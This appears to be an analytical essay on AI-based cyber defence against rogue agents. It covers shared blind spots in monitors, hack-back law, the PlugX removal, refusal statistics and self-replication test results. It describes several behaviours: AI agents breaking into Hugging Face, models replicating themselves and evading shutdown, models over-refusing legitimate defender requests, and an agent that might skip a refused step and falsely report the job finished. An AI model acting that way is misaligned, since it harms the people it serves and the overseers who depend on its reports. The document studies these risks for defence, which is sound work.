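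Checks that don't use AI avoid shared training altogether. A bank can require a phone call before any transfer above a certain amount, and a laboratory can compare orders with a fixed list of dangerous DNA sequences. These checks can make mistakes too, but there is little reason to expect the same mistakes a language model makes. They don't have to be very good to help, as the table of three monitors showed. However, simple rules also delay honest customers, and they handle disguise badly, as the simple search of Hugging Face's logs did. Rausand and Lundteigen add that some industries avoid mixing different kinds of equipment because the extra complexity leads to maintenance mistakes.

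Human reviewers are a more independent check than another model, though how much more is uncertain. Kohli found that human annotators provided 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on the three datasets, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models. This comparison favors people, because the answer most people chose was counted as correct. People also make the same mistakes as each other, as Knight and Leveson's students did, and reviewers who rely on an AI system's summary of events will repeat its mistakes.

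Reviewers who see only the events that a monitor has flagged can't catch anything that all the monitors missed, so they also need to examine a random sample of unflagged events. Suppose a company records a million events a day and people check one in a thousand, at five minutes each. That takes about 83 hours of work a day, or about ten full-time staff. They would have only a 0.1 percent chance of seeing any particular event, and about a 10 percent chance of seeing at least one step of a 100-step attack. This is expensive, but it is one of the few ways for a company to find blind spots that its monitors share.

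### Many users, few kinds of model

Diffusion would give more people access to AI, but they might not have different AI. Kim and colleagues mention a Hugging Face leaderboard with more than 2,000 models, and the overlap they measured suggests that many of these are variations on a few. In their simulation, 20 employers each picked a language model at random to rank the same job applicants, then interviewed the top quarter. About 20 percent of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3 percent if the employers had ranked people at random. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, so not all of this is shared error, but choosing among many models clearly didn't give the employers 20 independent opinions.

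Competition probably won't fix this, because most buyers want the most accurate model they can afford, and the most accurate models are the most alike. That similarity weakens Buterin's hope that the second-strongest AI could protect people from the strongest. The two could share a blind spot, or a misaligned goal, even if different companies built them.

Nonproliferation plans concentrate this weakness. If only a handful of companies have the best models, a leaked model, a bad update or a government order could affect every vetted defender at once. Diffusion protects better against supplier failures and shared refusals because defenders can change models. Hugging Face, for example, was able to switch to GLM-5.2. Diffusion helps much less with weaknesses that models share because they were trained similarly. It also gives attackers copies to practice on, which matters most if defenders use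 the same models.

Similarity can help defenders, however, when both sides are searching for software flaws, as Garfinkel and Dafoe pointed out. A browser maker benefits from searching its own code with the same model criminals use, as long as it fixes what it finds. But if a company uses that model to watch for intruders, the criminals can learn in private what its monitor will miss.

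## What defender systems are allowed and willing to do

Detecting an intruder is of little use if nobody is allowed to respond. Many people think defenders are at a disadvantage because they have to obey rules and attackers don't. otto.barten and Martin argue that an intent-aligned defender system can't in practice work outside the law, because the people or companies it acts for are liable for what it does. LeCun's good AI might therefore not be allowed to stop the bad one.

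They also doubt that a powerful defender could get away with occasionally bending the rules. A stronger AI would face a bigger public backlash, and a strong enough one might have to take over the world to break even a minor law. Legislators could write looser rules for defensive AI, but these might endanger citizens and would be hard to pass.

The Hugging Face attack gives this argument little support. Hugging Face, Modal and OpenAI each acted on their own systems, so nobody had to enter someone else's computer without permission. The law would have mattered much more if Modal had refused to help, or if the agents' owner had wanted the attack to continue.

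### Five kinds of defender

otto.barten and Martin list five kinds of organization that fight hostile people, and suggest that a defender system could take the form of any of them.

| Form | Whose systems it may act on | Where | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private security company | Its clients' | Wherever the clients' systems are | Few legal options on anyone else's servers |
| Police | Those of people who break the law | Its own state's territory | Can act only once somebody has broken a law |
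| Army | A foreign adversary's | Abroad | Must follow the law of war, and other states may see its actions as acts of war |
| Security service | Those of its secret targets | At home or abroad | Discovery could start a conflict |
| Sovereign | Any that the constitution lets the state act on | Wherever the state may act | May need a democratic mandate of its own |

The "sovereign" is an AI that has taken over the functions of a state and closely advises its leader. The other four already exist with human staff. This is a sketch, not a legal analysis, and the details differ by country.

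Suppose the furniture shop refuses to stop its agent, and one of the agent's three servers is abroad. The supplier's security company can reject the orders and block the login, but it can't delete the agent from the servers. The police can act against the two servers at home if somebody has broken a law, but they need foreign police to help with the third. The army could reach the third server without that country's permission, but the harm seems too small to justify an international incident.

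### Entering someone else's computer

Companies may monitor their own networks and block malicious traffic there. "Hacking back" typically means acting on someone else's network, according to the legal publication Lawfare. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) forbids this, even for victims of an attack. Stener's *Delegating Hacking Back* reports that Congress has twice declined to change the law, citing concerns about attribution, foreign policy and immunity.

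The July attack shows why attribution is a serious concern. The agents were working from a machine that belonged to one of Modal's customers, so it was safer for Hugging Face to ask Modal than to hack back, which might have damaged a bystander's computer.

The US government has nevertheless begun to let companies do some of this work. The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), a presidential memorandum of August 12, sets up a program in which vetted American companies may spy on foreign criminal groups' computers and disrupt them. One official from the Justice Department and one from the Department of Homeland Security must review every operation and approve it in writing. Each company may have to put up at least $1 million, which it loses if it breaks its contract. A company must stop and report any operation that strays onto a computer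 in the United States.

The program would cover a foreign gang that attacks hospitals with AI agents. It excludes groups that a foreign government wholly directs, so it might not cover a state-sponsored group like GTG-1002, although officials are supposed to assume a group is independent unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. It doesn't seem to cover rogue agents, because an agent that nobody directs is not a "foreign group", and the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from an American company.

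KVPR's *Trump administration wants to allow companies to hack foreign cybercriminals* (2026) points out that the memorandum doesn't change the anti-hacking laws. The law firm Cooley warns in *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to 'Hack Back'* (2026) that participants could still face legal action under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Expanding cyber capabilities against transnational crime* asks who would protect a company if an approved operation damaged a third party's systems. By mid-October, the government was still looking for people to lead the program and hadn't settled how to pay or protect the companies, according to DiMolfetta's *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* (2026).

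In *Is "Hackback" Official US Cybersecurity Strategy?*, Schneier calls private hacking back "an incredibly dumb idea". He is responding to an earlier White House strategy that hinted at such a program. He accepts counterattack as a tactic in war but objects to it in peacetime.

The police have a different problem, because it isn't clear that a rogue agent's break-in is a crime. Under the CFAA, prosecutors have to show that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorized. A person who did what the agents did to Hugging Face would almost certainly face charges, but nobody at OpenAI told the agents to do it. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, said he wouldn't look to the current CFAA for such cases (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*). Elimu Kajunju, an AI governance lawyer, thinks only the first company this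 happened to could claim it didn't know, since everyone has now seen what agents can do.

These lawyers were discussing whether to punish the companies, but the question also affects containment. If no one has committed a crime, the police may find it harder to get a warrant for the machine running an agent. The agent's owner or the cloud company could still shut the agent down voluntarily.

### Sixteen months to remove PlugX

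With a court's permission, police can delete harmful software from private computers without asking each owner first. In January 2025, the US Justice Department announced that the FBI had removed a program called PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks in the United States. Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used it to control the machines and steal information, and most of the owners did not know it was there.

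The removal depended on a weakness in PlugX. The French security company Sekoia found that whoever controlled the program could order it to delete itself. French police took over the server that the hackers used to send commands, and the FBI tested the delete command to make sure it wouldn't harm anything else on the computers or collect their contents. The FBI then obtained warrants to send the command to machines in the United States, and told the owners through their internet providers.

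Sekoia found the server in September 2023, and the French police controlled it by July 2024, according to Courthouse News. The first of the nine American warrants came in August 2024, and the last expired on January 3, 2025. The operation took about 16 months, 11 of them before the first American warrant. By comparison, the agents spent two and a half days inside Hugging Face.

The comparison is a little unfair, because PlugX had been around for years and nobody was rushing to stop it. Judging by the dates, getting control of the server and finding a safe way to delete PlugX took longer than getting approval from the American courts, since the first warrant came soon after the French police had the server. An AI agent may have no delete command, and its owner may not lose control of it as easily.

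Court-authorized operations against networks of hijacked devices are not rare. In January 2024, the US Justice Department used a court order to disrupt a network of hundreds of hijacked routers that Russian military intelligence was using. Governments could probably move faster against an AI agent if they agreed in advance who would request which orders from which courts.

### Refusing the wrong people

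A defender system may also refuse work that the law allows. Hosted models refused to read Hugging Face's attack log. Soon afterwards, its chief executive, Clément Delangue, told Fortune (2026), in *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI*, that attackers "obviously don’t respect any guardrails" and that defenders need the same capabilities. The company makes its money from open models, so he has an interest in that conclusion.

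Attackers who run their own models don't have to deal with guardrails, but those using hosted models must work around them, as GTG-1002 did until it lost its accounts.

Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, measured how often guardrails hinder defenders. They took 2,390 requests to AI models from a competition in which student teams protect live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, but the models refused or answered evasively 12.2 percent of the time, including 43.8 percent of the time for securing a system against attack and 34.3 percent for analyzing malicious software. No model refused to analyze logs, which suggests that Hugging Face's trouble came from the attack commands in its log.

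The model refused 30.5 percent of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload," compared with 11.2 percent of the rest. Telling the model that the work was authorized made refusals more likely. Students who did so were refused 21.8 percent of the time, compared with 11.6 percent for those who didn't. When the researchers removed these statements from the refused requests and tried again, the refusal rate fell to 13.7 percent.

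This may be because models have learned to distrust people who claim to be security researchers, since people who want a model to misbehave often make that claim. GTG-1002 falsely told Claude much the same thing as the students did.

The study tested three models from 2024, and newer ones may be better at telling defenders from attackers. The researchers used simple text patterns to spot refusals, and counted vague advice as a refusal. Judging from the overall refusal rate, only about one request in twenty contained the suspicious words, and about as many claimed authorization. The most striking result, a 50 percent refusal rate for requests that did both, therefore probably comes from very few requests.

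Refusals could be a bigger problem for a defender system that works on its own. A student whose question is refused can rephrase it, but an agent might skip the refused step and report that it had finished the job. Campbell and colleagues also worry that operators will naturally begin an agent's instructions by saying that it is authorized to analyze threats, the kind of statement that raised the refusal rate in the competition.

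### Proving who is asking, or asking nobody

One remedy is to verify people's identities before the conversation begins, as OpenAI's Daybreak does. Authority is then tied to the account rather than to a claim that anyone could type. Because a stolen account would have the same authority, the provider still has to monitor how members use the model. Members also depend on the provider, which can close their access, and they have to send it their logs, which may contain live passwords.

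The other remedy is to run an open-weight model on one's own machines, as Hugging Face did. Nobody can withdraw the model in the middle of an attack, and the data stays on those machines. But the security training organization SANS notes that the leading hosted models are usually the best available, so a defender gets fewer refusals but usually a less capable model. Attackers can also study the same model for weaknesses, and no provider would notice if an employee used it to attack someone.

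Cost matters too. One reader of Hugging Face's announcement asked whether a small company without racks of expensive chips could do the same, and another replied that four small AI computers would be enough for GLM-5.2. The reply is unverified, but the question is also relevant to hospitals and schools.

Verified access and a company's own model each help only if the defender arranges them early. Verified access takes time to get, and an organization that applies during a break-in may get an answer after the attackers have left. SANS writes that "an exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is." *The Defender's Window*, by OpenAI president Greg Brockman, also tells companies to prepare in advance, but it recommends getting approval for OpenAI's Daybreak Blue and practicing with it. Brockman has an interest in recommending his company's product. A company that can afford to should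 probably do both, and use its own model for the most sensitive logs.

### Waiting for a person

Many organizations also limit their defender systems by requiring a person to approve important actions. In August 2026, Brockman wrote that AI makes the first assessment of almost all of OpenAI's security alerts. OpenAI is connecting more of these alerts to "bounded automated responses", while people still make the highest-impact decisions.

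Requiring a person to approve a shutdown limits how fast a defender can act. Palo Alto Networks' *Year of the Defender* reports that the fastest quarter of intrusions led to stolen data within 72 minutes in 2025, down from 285 minutes in 2024. Palo Alto sells security products, so it benefits from alarming figures, but the FBI has also described fast attacks. According to MeriTalk's *FBI Launches 90-Day Countershift Cyber Defense Campaign*, some attackers with an automated tool went from choosing a target to having privileged access in under three hours. If the person who has to approve a shutdown takes two hours to respond, the fastest attackers will already have stolen the data.

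MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) disagrees with the emphasis on speed, arguing that very few cyberattacks happen at "machine speed" and that attacks that aren't fully automated tend to hurt their victims most. GTG-1002's attacks also had to wait for people to approve the important steps, so a defender who responds within minutes is fast enough against an attacker like that.

How much a company should automate depends on how much damage a mistaken response would do. Suppose that one in 50 of a company's severe alerts is a real intrusion. If the defender system responds to each alert by locking one employee's account for half an hour, and each lock costs $100 in lost work, the company loses $5,000 for every real intrusion the system interrupts. If the system instead disconnects the payment system each time, at a cost of $50,000, the company loses $2.5 million. These numbers are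 invented, but most companies should be happy to automate the account locks and would want a person to decide whether to disconnect the payment system.

A company can also settle some decisions before an attack. In a campaign that began on November 30, the FBI tells organizations to decide who can act in an emergency and to require human approval for important decisions by AI tools. A company can do both if someone authorized to approve a shutdown is always on call.

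Keeping people in charge of the biggest decisions gives them less control than it seems to, because they decide only about the alerts that reach them. If AI assesses nearly every alert first, it also decides which ones people never see, or see too late, as at Hugging Face in July. Brockman suggests that companies start by letting AI only recommend actions, and later let it close narrowly defined false alarms by itself. Any random checks for missed attacks should include these closed alerts.

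People also make bad decisions after they get an alert. In June, OpenAI's staff got the alert and let the test continue, so a faster alert wouldn't have helped.

### What lawful defenders can ask for

otto.barten and Martin acknowledge that a lawful defender has advantages too, including money, staff, public credibility and the cooperation of the authorities. They don't try to weigh these against the freedom to break the law.

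The PlugX operation needed cooperation from a private company, French police, American judges, and internet providers that could reach people whose names the FBI may not have known. A criminal gang couldn't have arranged that. In July, Hugging Face brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the attack to the police. OpenAI shared what it knew because both companies wanted the same thing, and thieves don't normally get that kind of help from their rivals.

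Authorized access also lasts longer than stolen access. A security team can keep its employer's permission to use every server for years, while an intruder with a stolen password loses access when somebody notices. The team can also ask a program's developers to fix it, or a bank to freeze a payment.

Attackers can get some of this help through deception. GTG-1002 got a leading AI model to help it for a while, and a rogue agent with stolen money could hire staff. But attackers lose the help once people find out, and hiding takes effort that defenders can spend on other things.

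Public trust is harder to measure. Victims are more likely to report a break-in to an agency they trust, and Cybersecurity Dive quotes Brett Leatherman of the FBI as saying that the threat is becoming "untenable for any one organization to defend alone". Trust is also easy to lose. If a company in the new American program disabled a foreign hospital by mistake, other countries might stop helping the FBI, including against malware like PlugX.

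These advantages all depend on someone's cooperation. They help most when an agent runs on the machines of a company that responds to defenders, as in July. They help much less when the owner of the machines refuses and lives in a country whose police won't act. In that case the law does give attackers an advantage, because a private defender can protect its own systems and ask its government for help, but can't legally access the owner's machines to delete the agent.

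## What is left once an agent has copied itself widely

When an agent runs on one uncooperative owner's computer, defenders at least know where it is. If the agent had copied itself to thousands of machines in dozens of countries, defenders would have to deal with thousands of owners, most of whom wouldn't know it was there. And if each machine, or small group of machines, ran its own copy of an open-weight model, no provider could cut the agent off.

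### What an agent needs to last

*RepliBench*, a set of tests from AISI, divides self-replication into four tasks: getting resources such as money, getting the model's weights, installing them on new computers, and staying there for a long time. Defenders can try to block each one.

An agent built on an open-weight model can copy itself without stealing anything, but one built on a hosted model would have to steal the weights from the developer, who can guard them and watch for very large transfers.

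The agent can rent computers or break into them. Cloud companies and banks can check who their customers are and close accounts, and banks can also freeze stolen money. *RepliBench* found that models struggled to pass these identity checks. But an agent that hijacks all its machines needs little money, so the only defense is for the machines' owners to secure them.

Keeping the copies running gets less attention. Programs crash, owners wipe or unplug their machines, and passwords change. The agents that attacked Hugging Face crashed the server they were using to communicate, and a self-sufficient agent would have to recover from such accidents indefinitely. Defenders make it harder for the agent to keep going every time they remove a copy, even if they never find them all.

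### How well models can copy themselves

In 2024, METR described rogue replication as a distinct threat, in which agents gather resources and evade shutdown without anyone in control. AISI had been testing the skills this requires. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time on 11 of the *RepliBench* tests, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded over 60 percent of the time. AISI still thought that models were unlikely to succeed at replicating in the real world. The tests were simplified, and models did worst at the later stages, where they had to install themselves on new computers and keep their access. An agent with a 60 percent chance at each of four stages would get through all four only about 13 percent of the time. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* notes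 that AISI also had no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously.

Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, told models to break into a deliberately vulnerable server and set up a working copy of an AI model there. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6 percent of its attempts, and Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81 percent. OpenAI's models went from 0 to 33 percent in about seven months. These hosted models had no access to their own weights, so they installed an open-weight model instead. Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model small enough to run on a single data-center chip, copied itself in 33 percent of its attempts. In one run it spread through three more machines on three continents in 2 hours and 41 minutes before the researchers stopped it.

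The rates leave out runs in which the model refused the task. GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time, though anyone running an open-weight model can train it not to refuse. The targets were also much easier than real ones. Each had a single simple weakness and no other defenses, and the researchers gave the agent each target's address. Few servers reachable from the internet have suitable chips, and Air and colleagues think finding ones that do is probably the main obstacle in the real world.

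An agent could avoid that obstacle by using cheap devices. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that 15 inexpensive Android TV boxes could run a fairly large model together, though slowly, according to Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns*. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the separate tasks but couldn't reliably complete the sequence. GLM-5.2, a much stronger open-weight model, completed it in a test with some security measures removed. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that Anthropic projected small models could reach this level by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at the same rate. Anthropic did not demonstrate replication through commercial data centers.

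Outside experts disagreed about how much this matters. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, saw "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in the post, according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, worried about a worm that could improvise ways into new devices. Both reactions are reasonable, because the study shows that slow, cheap replication is physically possible but does not show that it would work against ordinary defenses.

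Ordinary botnets, which are networks of hijacked devices, already survive for years on such hardware. One called Kimwolf included more than 1.8 million Android devices. If an AI agent could take over as many devices and make them work together, it would have enough for 120,000 groups of 15.

An agent could also start on an AI company's own computers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. METR concluded that these agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", meaning agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them very hard to remove. It expected that to change substantially within months. Any participating company could have withdrawn without public notice, so one with worse results might have left.

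### When the copies outrun the defenders

Like a disease, a self-replicating agent keeps spreading only if each copy makes, on average, more than one new copy before defenders remove it.

Air and colleagues found that copying takes 30 to 60 minutes, and they cite an estimate that companies typically take 10 days to detect an intruder. The table is based on three success rates from their paper and the assumption that each copy finds one suitable machine a day.

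| Chance that an attempt works | New copies from each copy in 10 days | Time defenders have to remove each copy |
|---|---|---|
| 6% (Opus 4) | 0.6 | 17 days |
| 33% (Qwen3.6-27B) | 3.3 | 3 days |
| 81% (Opus 4.6) | 8.1 | 30 hours |

Removing each copy within 10 days would have been fast enough in the first case but far too slow in the third. Real success rates would be lower than in the test, and suitable machines may be much rarer than one a day. But even if each copy found only one suitable machine a week, an 81 percent success rate would let it make about 1.2 new copies in 10 days, so the number of copies would keep growing.

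Defenders can look for signs of copying. The larger Qwen model's weights take up about 119 gigabytes, and moving them, scanning networks and running chips at full load all leave traces. But companies that work with AI do the same things every day.

### Shutting down the internet, or worse

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three responses that the United States might be able to carry out quickly and alone if an agent had spread around the world and threatened a catastrophe. Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, told Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026) that "people throw out these wild options as viable possibilities" without checking whether they would work. He leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data center, and assumes that governments already know a rogue AI is responsible. In the RAND exercise run by Smith and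 colleagues, officials learned this only after a week.

One response is to shut down the global internet so that the copies can't spread further or coordinate, but the internet has no central switch. The US government could try to make the largest network operators stop directing traffic, but it would need nearly all of them, and most are probably outside the United States. It would be more likely to succeed with the domain name system, which turns website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organizations run the servers at the top of that system, and nine are American. But many networks keep their own copies of the addresses, so most lookups would probably keep working for about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Physically disconnecting everything isn't feasible, because there are more than 1,000 exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables, as well as private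 links and satellites. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but not stop it.

Even a successful internet shutdown would only stop the agent from spreading to other machines. Every existing copy would still be running, and people would have to organize to remove them without the internet. Meanwhile, payments, emergency services, traffic control and parts of the power system could fail, and some of these failures would kill people.

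The most extreme response is to explode nuclear warheads in space. Each would send out an electromagnetic pulse that causes voltage surges in wires and can destroy electronics on the ground. A single warhead produces a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometers, so Vermeer estimates that covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Nobody knows how much equipment the pulses would destroy. A building with metal walls and no windows weakens the pulse tenfold, and many large data centers have at least some shielding of this kind. The power grid is more exposed, so the attack could do more harm to the people fighting the AI than to the AI itself. The explosions would also look like a first strike to other nuclear powers, which might retaliate.

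### Hunting AI with AI

Vermeer thinks using AI is the best of the three unpromising options, though still highly speculative. In one of the two versions he describes, "digital vermin" would copy themselves onto the same machines as the rogue AI and use up the computing power on pointless calculations. They wouldn't have to recognize or understand the rogue AI. But the machines' owners would lose that computing power too, and the rogue AI might delete the vermin or lock them out. Vermeer would ideally include an off switch for use after the crisis, but the rogue AI might find it and use it first.

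A "hunter/killer AI" would search for copies of the rogue AI and delete them. This is the closest anyone has come to a detailed version of LeCun's machine built to destroy a malevolent one. Unlike LeCun, Vermeer gives a reason why the defender might have more computing power. The hunter could use whole data centers openly, while the rogue AI would have to rely on whatever it could steal. That computing power may help the hunter find a flaw in a device such as a TV box, but the hunter still has to get into the device.

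The hunter therefore needs much the same abilities as its target. It has to break into computers without their owners' consent, stay there while a capable opponent tries to remove it, and adapt when the opponent changes. If a person had to approve each deletion, the rogue AI could make new copies faster than anyone could delete them. Vermeer suspects that a hunter capable enough to win might be impossible to control, and that guardrails strict enough to control it might make it lose. This is a stronger objection than the general worry about powerful defenders, because a hunter that escaped human control would already be on thousands of other people's computers.

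A hunter that stayed loyal could still do a lot of damage by mistake. Suppose a million machines run legitimate AI models, 1,000 more run the rogue AI, and the hunter mistakes 1 percent of the legitimate models for the rogue. It would delete software from 10,000 innocent machines to clean 1,000, and some of those 10,000 might be in hospitals.

A weaker hunter would run only on machines whose owners had allowed it, as antivirus software does. It wouldn't have to break in, and an owner could remove it. This seems feasible, and Hugging Face's investigation already did something similar on one company's systems. It would miss machines whose owners refuse it or don't know they have a problem. Off-brand TV boxes that nobody updates would be an obvious place for agents to hide.

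Vermeer suggests using the hunter first, then the shutdown, with the nuclear pulse as a last resort. But each step could undo the one before it. A hunter can't reach new machines after the internet is down, and a pulse could destroy the data centers the hunter runs on. Vermeer doubts that even all three together would be enough, and concludes that governments should agree on joint responses before a crisis and put most of their effort into prevention.

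### Hardening the targets first

Other RAND researchers are more hopeful. They suggest that practical safeguards could protect important infrastructure even from a superintelligent AI, and that many of the safeguards that keep people out today might be sufficient. Their examples include disconnecting computers from outside networks, enclosing them in metal that blocks radio signals, limiting how much data can pass in or out, and encryption. Several people would also have to approve any decision that an AI might talk someone into. As with several monitors, this helps much less if the same argument persuades all of them.

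Otto Barten, who helped write the post on the single domain theorem, sees a large advantage in hardening targets because it would protect people from a rogue AI, a terrorist's AI and a company trying to seize power, and would keep working after dangerous open-weight models had spread. But he thinks the RAND researchers rely too much on safeguards that people have already beaten. Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, reached computers that were not connected to the internet. An insider can be tricked into opening a metal enclosure or giving up an encryption key. He finds the idea of requiring several people more convincing, though he isn't sure it would work.

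He also doubts that anyone would do the work in time. Water plants, food supplies, self-driving cars and weapons would need protection, the upgrades could take years, and many officials don't yet believe in the danger. He expects even timely hardening to fail against a superintelligent AI that invented new weapons.

Hardening doesn't have to be perfect to work against weaker agents. If owners secured half of the machines that an agent could use, each copy would spread half as fast and defenders would have twice as long to remove it. If each copy had been making 1.6 new ones, it would then make only 0.8, and the agent would die out.

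Anthropic's researchers recommend this kind of hardening, but they also advise preparing for a world where replicating agents are "here to stay". Judging by botnets, such a world could be tolerable if the agents are weak. *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* (Bonifacic, 2026) also describes the threat as less novel than it seems.

### Two weeks' difference

When defenders start matters more than almost anything they do later. Suppose an agent begins as one copy and doubles every five days, and a team can find and clean 50 machines a day. If the team starts on day 35, it faces 128 copies, which add about 19 more a day, and it finishes in four days. If it starts on day 49, it faces about 890 copies, which add more than 130 a day, so it keeps falling further behind. The team can no longer catch up if it starts after about day 42, when there are about 340 copies.

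After that, the team needs something that works on many copies at once. The FBI could use a delete command in PlugX, and OpenAI could switch off its own model. Neither option may exist for an agent running on open-weight models. Defenders would then need a faster way to hunt down copies, cooperation from a great many machine owners, or one of the options that Vermeer examined.

Starting early also makes mistakes less serious. If the team that began on day 35 missed one copy, that copy would take another five weeks to multiply back to 128 copies.
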